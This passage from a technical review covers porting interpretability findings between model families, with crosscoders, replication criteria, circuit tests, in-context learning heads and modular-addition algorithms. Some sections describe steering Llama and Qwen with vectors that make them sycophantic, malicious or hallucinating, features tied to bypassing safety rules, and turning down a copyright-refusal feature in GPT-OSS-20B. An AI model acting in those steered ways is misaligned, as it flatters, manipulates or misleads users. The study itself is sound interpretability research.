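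Jiralerspong and Bricken also excluded any activation whose norm was more than twice the median in its batch. Some Qwen activations had norms ten times the median, especially at the first token. Excluding them makes training more stable, but because special tokens are also skipped, the crosscoder has little chance of finding features tied to the start of the text, which some heads attend to by default.

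### Dedicated features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) counters the bias toward shared features by dividing the dictionary into three parts before training. In their main version, 5% of the features (about 6,550) belong only to model A, 5% only to model B, and 90% to both. Features in A's part can't read from or write to model B, so B's reconstruction error doesn't affect them.

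They first tested the design on synthetic data with known answers. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a space of 256 dimensions, and made 2.5% exclusive to each model. Model A's activations were sums of a few active concepts. Model B's were built the same way, after a random affine map had changed the directions. A feature counted as recovering a concept if their cosine similarity was above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

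On average over five seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or a variant that reserves some features for shared concepts. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the more realistic case. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the DFC.

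The DFC also usually produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they want to screen new models for unexpected behaviour, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one. In a port, a false positive can be worse than a missed difference, since it would lead the researcher to report that the target model lacks a feature it has.

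The synthetic test is also easier than a real comparison. Each shared concept has an exact counterpart in the other model by construction, and one affine map connects them all. Real models may differ in how they divide concepts, with one using several features for a concept that the other represents with a single feature.

Dividing the dictionary also makes R uninformative for dedicated features, because a DFC fixes it at exactly 1 or 0 whether or not the models differ. In the Llama and Qwen crosscoder, both dedicated parts contained features for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that these may be false positives, or that the models may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. If two such features are active on the same text, latent decoupling is a simpler explanation.

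### Steering Qwen with vectors from Llama

The crosscoder is useful for a port only if d^A and d^B have the same meaning in their own models. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with three persona vectors, directions that make Llama act in an evil or sycophantic way or make it hallucinate. They found these vectors without the crosscoder and translated them for Qwen in three steps:

1. Find the ten shared features whose Llama directions have the highest cosine similarity w_i to the persona vector.
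2. Average those features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity: v^B = Σ w_i d_i^B / Σ w_i.
3. Rescale the result to the length of the original vector.

| Persona | Highest similarity | What the closest features concern | Effect in Llama | Effect in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.38 | Emotional first-person language, sarcasm, informal blog writing | Flattery and excessive agreement | Very similar |
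| Evil | 0.35 | Torture, manipulation, attempts to bypass safety rules | Dark and nihilistic | Manipulative and predatory |
| Hallucinating | 0.26 | Formal writing, corporate or legal language, numbered lists | Invented Nobel Prize winners | Invented Nobel Prize winners |

The sycophantic vector gave the closest match. The evil vector made both models malicious, but in different ways. The hallucinating vector is the hardest to interpret, because none of its ten closest features is about making up facts. The closest, a feature for satirical news with fictional scenarios, accounts for only about 7% of the vector's squared length (0.26²), compared with 14% for the sycophantic vector's closest feature. The translated vector may have made Qwen write in the confident style of a reference work, with the false names as a side effect.

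These results are the best evidence so far that features correspond across families, because the crosscoder had not been trained on the persona vectors. However, Jiralerspong and Bricken give sample replies but no scores for how strongly or how often each persona appeared. A stronger test would score many replies and compare the translated vector with one derived directly in Qwen and one built from ten random shared features.

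### Testing whether a feature is exclusive

For features labelled exclusive, Jiralerspong and Bricken devised a test that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They learn an affine stitching map between the two models and use it to carry a feature's direction from its own model to the other. They then steer both models at 11 strengths on three open-ended prompts, such as "What's on your mind?". Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the two models' behaviour from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is:

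exclusivity = 6 − similarity

A score of 5 means the behaviour did not transfer. The test compared 500 features sampled from each part of the DFC with the 500 most one-sided features for each model in a standard crosscoder, after removing features that were inactive, were hard to interpret or had no clear steering effect. Scores for the DFC's exclusive features were concentrated at 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's one-sided features scored 1. Shared features scored almost the same in both.

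A high score can come from a failed transfer. One feature with a score of 5 made Llama write about floating islands, while Qwen produced broken text about "the user". Qwen can presumably represent a floating island, so the map more likely produced a meaningless direction. Other random examples with a score of 5 include features for hiking trails, winter weather and the Django web framework.

The published formula may contribute to this problem. It adds the map's constant vector to every feature it transfers, whereas Chen and colleagues' formula for decoder vectors correctly omits the constant, because a decoder vector is a direction. If the code follows the published formula, every transferred feature includes the same irrelevant vector, which could explain why several unrelated features made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user".

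Steering experiments provide additional evidence for the best-supported exclusive features. Steering one feature in Qwen made its answers more or less aligned with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and steering another in Llama produced claims of American superiority. Each feature had a strong effect across 30 prompts in its own model and almost none in the other. In GPT-OSS-20B, a third feature controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, although when it was turned down, the model mostly made up the text instead of reproducing it.

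Even these features did not appear in every run. The table covers the five DFCs for Llama and Qwen. One has 1% of its features dedicated to each model, another has 3%, and the other three have 5%.

| Feature | DFC runs that found it | Found by the standard crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 5 of 5 | Yes, in a less exclusive form |
| American exceptionalism | 4 of 5 | No |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | 3 of 5 | No |
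| Hong Kong's status | 2 of 5 | No |
| Taiwan's status | 2 of 5 | No |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 of 5 | No |

Anthropic calls the first two results reasonably consistent, but the count for CCP alignment is generous because it groups features with quite different descriptions. In one run the feature covers dissidents and religious groups in China, and in another it covers authoritarian governments in general. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a CCP alignment feature in the DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is not an independent replication.

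### Using a crosscoder in a port

Suppose the source hypothesis is that Llama has a plural-subject feature that raises the logit of "are", and the target is Qwen. The researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Find crosscoder features that are active on the same text as the source feature and point in a similar direction in Llama. There may be several.
2. If a match is in the shared part, take its Qwen direction as the candidate. Check that Qwen's activations alone can activate the feature.
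3. Remove the candidate direction from Qwen's activations on prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet", and measure the change in the logit difference between "are" and "is". Compare the change with the effect of removing random shared features with similar activations.
4. If the only match is in Llama's dedicated part, look in Qwen's dedicated part for a feature that is active on the same text. Then train the crosscoder again with another seed.

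If step 4 finds nothing in several runs, the researcher has reason to suspect that Qwen has no direct counterpart. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that an exclusive feature has no direct linear equivalent in the other model, which may still have learned the concept. Qwen could represent plural subjects with a combination of features, so a missing counterpart doesn't rule out the behaviour or the algorithm. The counterpart could also be in the roughly 18% of activation variance that the crosscoder left unexplained.

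A shared feature is only a starting point for porting a circuit. Each crosscoder in the study covers one middle layer per model, whereas the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small runs from layer 0 to layer 11. Covering a whole circuit would require crosscoders at several depths and a choice of which layers to pair. If Qwen computes plurality later than Llama does, a crosscoder on the two middle layers could label the feature as exclusive to Llama even though it appears in a later layer of Qwen.

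The features that Jiralerspong and Bricken tested most thoroughly concern topics and behaviours, such as politics, copyright and flattery. Nobody has yet shown that a crosscoder can match positional information, such as the S-inhibition heads' record of where a repeated name first occurred, between model families. The alignment procedure also discards some of the tokens that might carry positional information.

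A crosscoder also contains no edges, so the researcher would still have to patch the route from the plural-subject feature to the logits separately in each model.

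## What counts as a successful replication?

A finished port yields accuracies, patching effects, faithfulness scores and perhaps matched features, only some of which agree with the source model's. Whether these results count as a replication depends on the criterion. The table lists six criteria in use, from weakest to strongest.

| Criterion | What it rules out | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
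| Same behaviour: the target model does the task | Models with no mechanism to find | Any other way of reaching the answer, including a shortcut |
| Same variable: the model represents the same intermediate information and uses it | Solutions that never compute that information | Other ways of computing it |
| Same roles: some components do each job | Solutions without components of that kind | Components that do their jobs but don't depend on one another as claimed |
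| Same connections: one role changes what the next one does | Roles that merely exist side by side | A real but minor route, with most of the effect elsewhere |
| Sufficiency: the listed parts do the task alone | Accounts that omit something essential | Very large sets, and sets that outperform the full model |
| Prediction: the account gives the right answer for new cases | Accounts that fit only the prompts they came from | Rival accounts that predict the same thing |

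Meeting the first criterion reveals little about the mechanism. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that chooses the masculine article "el" in a sentence about a doctor. The output is plausible even if the model relied on a stereotype about the profession. *Start Making Sense(s)* compares random seeds and concludes that models may use different mechanisms for the same ability even when they share an architecture and training data.

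The second criterion requires an intervention, because researchers can often read information from activations that the model doesn't use. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied sums such as (a ± b) × c in Qwen2.5-7B. A direction in the residual stream clearly showed whether the model had to add or subtract inside the brackets. Pushing activations along this direction should have made the model perform the other operation, but it produced that operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way. (In one of the two directions, the push hardly affected the output at all.)

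A port that stops at ablation and repair can also assign a head the wrong role. In the same model, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on questions about clock times and by at most 0.486 nats on other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's normal output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results suggested that the head signaled which operation to perform. Quirke then moved its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats. But a control that left the operation unchanged raised it by 1.338 nats, so the head carried general information about the prompt.

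### Fresh prompts and statistical tests

As with single heads, a set chosen for its large effects has to be tested again on fresh prompts and against a matched control.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such comparisons into formal tests. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts. Shi and colleagues allow 40% to 60%.
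- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added to it.

Two looser tests compare the circuit with random circuits. The sufficiency test checks whether it is more faithful than at least 90% of them, and the partial necessity test checks whether removing it does more damage than removing a random one. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, a circuit must beat at least 96 to pass.

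The table gives the results of the strict tests for six circuits.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits that researchers built into a model | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

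The IOI and Greater-Than circuits did much better on the looser tests. They were more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges, and removing them did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI edges and 50% of the Greater-Than edges without losing faithfulness.

The tests have weaknesses that matter for a port. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no problem, so using fewer prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not study how often these tests miss a real difference. The damage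 from removing a circuit can also be misleading. Removing the IOI circuit did more harm than removing everything when they substituted activations from corrupted prompts, but not when they used zero ablation.

### The in-context learning circuit

Gao and Gao tested one circuit against most of these criteria in three base models from different families: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The model has to label a new sentence using examples in the prompt, such as complaints labelled "bar" and compliments "foo". An arrow comes before each label, and the model answers after the last arrow.

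They worked out the mechanism mainly in Qwen:

1. Each label token acts as a slot, which stores two things in its residual stream: the label itself and the class of the sentence before it.
2. About twenty writer heads in the middle layers put the class there. They attend from the label token back to its sentence.
3. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers work at the final arrow. They attend to the slots whose class matches the new sentence and copy the labels.
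4. A gate controls the reading. It is a direction in the residual stream at the final arrow that signals whether any label has occurred more than once. If none has, the readers mostly attend to position zero and copy no label. Sixteen duplicate-token heads in early layers help to set the gate.
5. About two dozen brake heads lower the score of the most recent label, which offsets the readers' preference for recent examples.

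Late attention heads and MLP blocks then relay much of what the readers have collected to the logits.

Gao and Gao count a link in this chain as replicated if the same intervention has an effect with the same sign, its 95% interval excludes zero, and the matched control stays within noise. The effects can differ in size.

Gao and Gao also divide the account into parts that the architecture forces and parts that depend on training. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to retrieve still has to attend somewhere. If a label token stores a class, other positions can only match against it through that token's keys. Gao and Gao expect these parts in every transformer that does the task, and would count a fourth model without them as evidence against the account. The number and location of the heads and the strength of the gate can vary. For example, on prompts where no label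 repeats, Llama produces a label 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen.

### What replicated

To test the readers, Gao and Gao made a second version of each prompt in which one example sentence belongs to the other class. They patched the outputs of only the twenty main readers from this version into the original run. The table gives the change, in nats, in the margin between the right and wrong labels, for labels made of rare words.

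| Intervention | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the second version of the whole prompt | −1.80 | −2.05 | −1.92 |
| Patch in only the readers' outputs | −1.08 | −2.16 | −0.86 |
| Also hold the inputs of late attention heads fixed | −0.81 | −1.38 | −1.02 |
| Also hold the inputs of late MLP blocks fixed | −0.39 | −0.79 | −1.09 |
| Patch in sixteen random heads instead | not listed | −0.11 | −0.16 |

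The readers' handoff (the second row) replicated in both target models. It carries 60% of the full effect in Qwen, 105% in SmolLM3 and 45% in Llama. In both target models, it carries far more of the effect than random heads do.

The late relay replicated only in SmolLM3. Holding the late components fixed should block the relay and shrink the effect, as it does in SmolLM3 and Qwen. In Llama the effect doesn't shrink, and Gao and Gao conclude that Llama's readers reach the logits without a relay. But the experiment held only layers 22 to 27 fixed, and Llama's readers start at layer 14, so it would have missed a relay between layers 14 and 22.

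The results for the gate were mixed. Adding its direction at the final arrow raised the margin in all three models. Removing the direction from the readers' queries reversed 26% of this gain in Qwen, 12% in SmolLM3 and 48% in Llama at the normal strength. Removing a random direction reversed almost none of the gain in the two target models.

Removing the duplicate-token heads moved the gate signal as predicted in all three models, but Gao and Gao found the predicted change in the answer only in Qwen. In Qwen, the margin fell by 0.28 nats on prompts with repeated labels and rose by 0.15 on prompts without them. For each of the other two models, they give only one figure over 60 prompts, +0.90 in SmolLM3 and −0.39 in Llama. If the 60 include both kinds of prompt, as the design suggests, this figure can't test the prediction, because the margin should move in opposite directions on the two kinds.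 Gao and Gao suggest that the duplicate-token heads also carry other information in these models.

The clearest successful replication involves Llama's brake heads. When Gao and Gao removed 288 Llama heads one at a time, no head changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by less than about 0.03, so a search for individual brake heads would have found almost nothing. They then removed the 24 highest-ranked brake heads together on fresh prompts. The margin rose by 1.90 nats (95% interval 1.12 to 2.67), compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. The equivalent figures in Qwen are 1.39 and 0.22.

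### Predicting attention on new prompts

Gao and Gao also describe each reader's attention with a formula. The share of attention that a head gives to the matching slots should be:

share = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + c)

Here N is the number of slots and n the number that match the new sentence. L measures how much more strongly the head attends to a matching slot than to a non-matching one, and c covers position zero and all other tokens. Each head has its own L and c. For example, a head with L = 2 and c = 20 gives 63% of its attention to the matching slots if 6 of 12 match, and 24% if 1 of 4 matches.

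The formula follows from the way attention works, so a good fit alone is weak evidence. The claim to test is that L and c stay the same when the prompt changes. Using L and c fitted on prompts with twelve examples, the formula predicted attention on prompts with one example per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

The formula failed on prompts with eighteen examples. Gao and Gao had set a limit of 0.07 for the median error, but it was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. In both models, the reader heads give a nearly fixed total of attention to matching slots, so adding examples splits that total among more slots. The formula therefore needs correcting, but because it failed in the same way in both families, the result is evidence that their reader heads work alike.

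### The reference values in the sufficiency test

Gao and Gao tested whether the named heads are enough by keeping them and replacing every other head's output at the final arrow with a reference value. All earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the slots but not how it fills them.

The result depended almost entirely on the choice of reference value. When the researchers used average outputs on ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random heads or no heads at all. They then switched to outputs from similar prompts, but mistakenly took these from the next prompt in the list, where the data stored several copies of each prompt in a row, identical except for the labels. For invented labels, the next prompt had the same sentences and answer under different label names, so it could supply information that the circuit should have computed. For meaningful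 labels, it had the two labels swapped, so it supplied the opposite answer.

After they corrected this error, the margin for 79 named heads in Qwen, on labels like "foo" and "bar", fell from 0.49 nats above the full model's margin to 0.28 nats below it. The full model's margin is 0.55 nats, so these heads keep about half of it. The error made the circuit look better in this test and worse in others, and someone porting the circuit with the same data layout could repeat the error in every model.

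Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that they had found using meaningful labels. The resulting circuit of 189 heads, about 16% of Qwen's total, gives a margin of 1.44 nats, compared with 0.55 for the full model. Gao and Gao consider the circuit complete in the layers that matter. If the standard is matching the full model, however, the circuit overshoots by a factor of 2.6, because the test removes many other heads that lower the margin.

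### How strict is the rule?

Sign agreement is a lenient standard. Gao and Gao report that effects differ between models by up to a factor of three, and the gap is sometimes larger. In one set of experiments, changing the class of one sentence moved the margin by −2.87 nats in Qwen and −0.23 in Llama, although the prompt sets differed in size. A route that carries 60% of the effect in the source model and 5% in the target would count as replicated, even though the target mostly relies on something else. Requiring an interval that excludes zero doesn't prevent this, because almost any effect will meet that requirement with enough prompts.

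A real effect can fail the rule when there are too few prompts. Removing Llama's readers lowered the margin by 0.56 nats on prompts with twelve examples, but changed it by −0.06 nats on prompts with six examples (interval −0.32 to 0.21). Llama's full margin on these shorter prompts is 0.40 nats, so the interval includes both no effect and a loss of 80% of the margin. The result is therefore undetermined rather than negative.

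A null result counts when the experiment could have detected the effect. Quirke observed the effect in 0 of 32 trials, which gives a 95% upper limit of 10.9% on its rate. This is below the 30% that Quirke had chosen beforehand as a meaningful rate.

The condition on controls should also be stricter. On prompts with four examples, removing Llama's readers changed the margin by −0.13, but removing twenty random heads changed it by +0.23. A better condition would require the interval for the difference between the effect and its control to exclude zero. Gao and Gao mostly give one value per random control, whereas Shi and colleagues used 100 random circuits, which also show how much the control varies.

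Parts of a circuit that the architecture forces are weak evidence that models have converged on the same solution. One of Gao and Gao's experiments swaps the two labels throughout the prompt, then patches the label tokens' keys and values at every layer. This reproduces the full effect in all three models (−7.18, −5.55 and −4.92 nats). The result passes their rule, but Gao and Gao prove that the patch would reproduce the full effect in any transformer, even one with random weights, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens. Patches are informative when they cover only some layers, only keys or only values. Their table of effects gives separate key and value figures only for Qwen.

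Their list of forced parts is also too long. A model could store each label together with its class at the line break after the label, since that position can attend to both. They describe the large number of readers as forced because no head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, but they measured this limit in a trained model. A small transformer they trained from scratch needed only one or two readers, and it developed a gate only when training penalised it for retrieving labels that never repeat. Finding a gate in all three large models is therefore better evidence of convergence than it would be if the gate were forced.

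In *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), whether a result replicates depends on how the criterion is worded. Anthropic researchers had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line. Injecting features for a different rhyme word changed the line's ending only when done at the line break before it. Jacopin repeated the injection in four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model, feature dictionary and rhyme. In all seven, as in Claude, the injection worked at exactly one position, but that position was at the end of the prompt, next to the rhyme word. All seven combinations therefore replicate the result if the criterion is "works at a single position", but none do if it is "works at the line break".

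Control experiments explain why the effect peaked at a single position. Random features also tended to have their largest effect at the last token, where an injection has the most direct route to the output. When Jacopin gave one model random weights, the effect almost vanished, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

Jacopin also replaced Gemma 2 2B's entire state at the line break with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%, while the original study's injections redirected 70% of lines. Jacopin calls the line-break claim "not recovered" rather than refuted, partly because the models are far smaller than Claude.

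### Stricter and looser standards

Strictness is most justified when someone wants to act on the result. A monitor or an edit designed for one model's readers will work in another model only if the second model's readers also carry much of the effect. A lenient rule also makes it easier for summaries to overstate the result. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which tests an automated checker of interpretability research, describes an IOI replication whose write-up claimed strong support despite a circuit performance of −4.2%.

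A very strict standard would reject good replications. The IOI circuit fails all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests in GPT-2 small, so requiring a port to pass them would hold it to a higher standard than the original. Exact values vary even when the model stays the same. *The Story is Not the Science* reports a replication in which the circuits overlapped but the score was 0.72 instead of 0.66, which the checker flagged as a discrepancy. That tolerance may suit a rerun of the same experiment, but it is too tight for a port, since even circuits from one model can differ by more. Requiring heads to be individually important would have missed Llama's brakes. Trott requires only a shared function as a minimum.

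A reasonable compromise is to let the heads and layers differ from those in the source model but require a minimum effect. The researcher could decide beforehand that each link must carry at least half the share of the effect that it carries in the source model, and clearly more than its control does. The researcher then judges each link separately and marks it "undetermined" if the experiment could not have detected an effect of that size.

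### A sample scorecard

The scorecard below applies this standard to the in-context learning circuit, with Qwen3-4B as the source. Percentages are for rare-word labels or the normal gate strength. The tables for the connection experiments don't include intervals, so those verdicts are based on the size of the effect compared with its control.

| Link | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Label tokens store the label and the class | Partly replicated: layers 21–29 carry over half of the label effect, but there are no separate figures for keys and values | Partly replicated: the middle layers carry the class, with the same gap in the figures |
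| Readers carry the class to the answer | Replicated: 105% of the effect (Qwen 60%) | Replicated: 45% |
| Late attention heads relay the readers' output | Replicated: 36% of the readers' effect (Qwen 25%) | Not found in layers 22–27; earlier layers untested |
| The gate acts through the readers' queries | Undetermined: 12% of the gate's effect (Qwen 26%), with no interval | Replicated: 48% |
| Duplicate-token heads move the gate signal | Same direction, but no random-head control listed | Same direction, but no random-head control listed |
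| Duplicate-token heads change the answer through the gate | Undetermined: one figure for all prompts | Undetermined: one figure for all prompts |
| Brakes lower the most recent label | Partly replicated: suppressing heads exist, but no comparison of a fixed set with random heads | Replicated: +1.90 nats, random heads +0.12 |
| Named heads are enough at the final arrow | Partly replicated: much better than random heads, but about double the full model's margin | Replicated for labels like "foo" (0.03 nats above the full model); too strong for rare words |
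| The attention formula predicts new prompts | Undetermined: it fits 7 of 8 heads, but nobody tested it on new kinds of prompt | Replicated for one example per class; fails on longer prompts, as in Qwen |

Gao and Gao conclude that the account replicates in both target models. The scorecard supports this conclusion for the readers in both models and for the brakes in Llama, but several other links remain open. Their summary lists 13 links, six of which have no result for Llama. Two further experiments would settle some of the open links. One would remove the duplicate-token heads separately for prompts with and without repeated labels, and the other would hold Llama's layers 15 to 21 fixed while patching the readers.

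## Why do ports fail, and how can the causes be told apart?

A weak or missing effect in the target model has at least seven possible causes, only one of which is that the model solves the task differently. The checks below start with those that take the least work. A researcher who skips the early ones can mistake a prompt problem or a bug for a difference between models.

### The target model does not do the task

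Patching effects become erratic, with shares far above 100% or signs that flip from prompt to prompt, when the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is close to zero. Measuring the logit difference on both prompts of every pair before any patching shows whether this is the cause.

A model may fail this test because of the prompt's wording rather than a lack of ability. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first gave three models bare prompts of the form "a + b =". Accuracy improved significantly when they added instructions, to 80.5% for GPT-J, 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B and 98.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. A few phrasings are worth trying before giving up on a target model.

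### The prompts no longer isolate the variable

Here the model answers correctly, but patching has effects where the hypothesis predicts none. The deciding test is a control pair like Gao and Gao's, which changes the wording but not the variable, so the answer should barely change.

The choice of corrupted prompt can change which heads a study finds, even when both prompts are well formed. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) pairs "226 - 68 =" with a random other problem such as "21 + 17 =", which changes both numbers and the operator. Kantamneni and Tegmark change only the first number. A head that carries the operator can therefore show up in the first study but not the second, although both studied GPT-J.

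### The code has a hook or normalisation error

Typical signs are effects of exactly zero everywhere, identical effects for every head, or a head that appears to change an earlier layer, which is impossible. Four quick tests find most such errors:

- Patch a run with its own activations. The logits should not change.
- Replace the whole residual stream after one layer, at every position, with the stream from the clean run. The corrupted run should now give the clean logits.
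- Add up the direct contributions of all heads, MLP blocks, embeddings and bias terms. They should equal the model's logit difference before any capping.
- Run the same code on the source model and reproduce a published number.

Adding up the contributions catches errors that the first two tests miss. Suppose a Gemma 2 model has a logit difference of 3.0, but the contributions add up to 5.2. The code may be reading each block's output before the extra normalisation, which would make every head's contribution wrong even though patching works.

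### The source claim was too narrow or wrong

If the code and prompts pass, the next step is to run the port's prompts and tests on the source model. If a claim fails there too, its failure in the port can't be attributed to the target model.

The published algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) has a gap of this kind. It outputs the name that occurs only once, so it gives no answer when both names occur twice, even though GPT-2 must still produce one.

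In August 2026, an online forum post reported a test of such prompts. The experimenter used sentences like "Later, John and Mary went to ___ Park. John gave a drink to", and filled the gap with either "Mary" or a word that isn't a name, such as "Cedar". Eight templates and 16 pairs of names gave 128 matched pairs of prompts. Repeating "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.84 across prompt pairs. The model preferred the right name on 95.4% of prompts without the repetition and 94.5% with it.

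The duplicate-token heads responded to the repeated "Mary", putting about 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention on the earlier one, compared with almost none when the park was called Cedar. But most S-inhibition heads still attended mainly to the second "John". So detecting a repeated name doesn't seem to be enough to suppress it. The S-inhibition heads also have to read the record of that repeat.

This test has several weaknesses. It comes from a forum post whose author asks readers to correct any misreading of the hypothesis, and it reports attention patterns without any patching. The control word also changes two things, since "Cedar" is neither a repeat nor a name. Using a third name instead, as in "Robert Park", would separate the two changes. The 128 pairs reuse the same templates and names, so the reported p-value of 0.0024 probably overstates the certainty.

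Wang and colleagues got a much larger effect when they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which raised the error rate by over 20 percentage points. "Mary" is the subject of that sentence but part of a place name in the forum test. The effect may depend on the repeated name's grammatical role or on its position, and neither experiment separates the two. For a port, the safer claim is that the model suppresses the name in the second subject position. Someone who instead tested whether a target model suppresses every repeated name could get the same negative result that GPT-2 would give.

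A claim can also be too narrow because of the prompts used to find the circuit. In Llama 3.1 8B, Rai and colleagues found a circuit for sums of three numbers that was also faithful on sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two did not work for three. A researcher who started from the two-number circuit and ported it with three-number prompts would see a failure that the target model did not cause.

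### Many heads share the role

The symptom is that no single head matters much, although patching all the heads together has a large effect. The test is to patch the k highest-ranked heads at once and calculate:

share(k) = effect of patching the top k heads / effect of patching all heads

A steeply rising curve points to a small group of heads. If the curve rises no faster than the one for random heads, the ranking is no better than chance.

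In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark needed 17 of 448 heads to reach 80% of the effect on addition. They could still assign roles in a slightly larger set of 20 heads, where eleven mostly bring the two numbers to the last position, five write the sum to the logits, and four do both. When they restricted the heads to these roles, they kept almost 80% of the effect of the heads' real outputs. A hypothesis about roles can therefore hold in a model where no head stands out. Bhardia and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B may have such a distributed circuit for comparing numbers.

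### Backup heads hide the ablation effect

The symptom is a head with a large direct contribution whose removal hardly changes the answer. Unlike heads that simply share a role, backup heads contribute more after the ablation than before it. To measure this, compare the other heads' direct contributions d_j in the two runs:

compensation = Σ (d_j after − d_j before) / d_h

Here d_h is the removed head's contribution in the intact model. In the invented 24-layer model above, head 20.5 made up for 1.3 of the 1.4 that head 18.2 had contributed, so the compensation is about 93%.

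Removing a large output can shrink the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that is left. All the remaining contributions rise a little, although no head has changed what it does. Holding the normalisation scale at its value from the intact run removes this effect.

The deciding test is to ablate the head again while holding the suspected backups at their normal outputs. If the logit difference now clearly falls, the backups were hiding the effect. If it still doesn't fall, something else is compensating, or the head's contribution is cancelled later in the model.

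Accuracy can hide the effect of an ablation even when no backup components take over. Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that follow one arithmetic rule, and accuracy on the problems where the rule applies fell by only 29% on average, from about 95%. One reason is that neurons following other rules still promoted the right answer. The logit difference would show the loss of the ablated neurons' contribution even on problems the model still answered correctly.

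### The target uses another algorithm

A different algorithm becomes the likely explanation only after these checks. The clearest examples come from small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2).

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Two of their networks, both fully accurate, place the numbers on circles, so that a number *a* becomes the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/59, where *k* is a whole number that sets the spacing. The two networks then process these points differently.

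The "clock" network adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Its score for each possible answer c is:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

The "pizza" network takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle. The line from the centre through that midpoint shows which answer is right, up to a doubling of the angle. The network can double the angle with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Its score is:

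pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the pizza score also depends on how far apart a and b are. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, three sums with the answer 2 show the difference.

| Sum | Distance between the numbers | Clock score for "2" | Pizza score for "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 4 + 10 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

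In the last row, the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different values of k.

Zhong and colleagues measured the difference in two ways. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the right answer's logit among sums with the same distance a − b, divided by its spread over all sums. It was 0.17 in the pizza network and 0.85 in the clock network. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two inputs. It was 99.4% in the pizza network, which adds the inputs before doing anything else, and 33.4% in the clock network. If the two measurements disagree, they treat low distance irrelevance as the better sign of a pizza and use symmetric gradients to rule out a clock.

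A weaker test could have missed the difference. For single circles isolated in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, but the clock formula still explained about 75%. Someone porting the clock hypothesis could have taken 75% for a rough replication. Checking for circles would not have distinguished the two networks either, because both have them.

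The architecture influenced which algorithm appeared. The pizza network gave every position equal attention, while the clock network used ordinary attention. In networks between these extremes, more attention made the clock more likely, and wider networks needed more attention to switch to it. Design differences between model families could plausibly have similar effects, but this evidence comes from one-layer networks trained on a single task.

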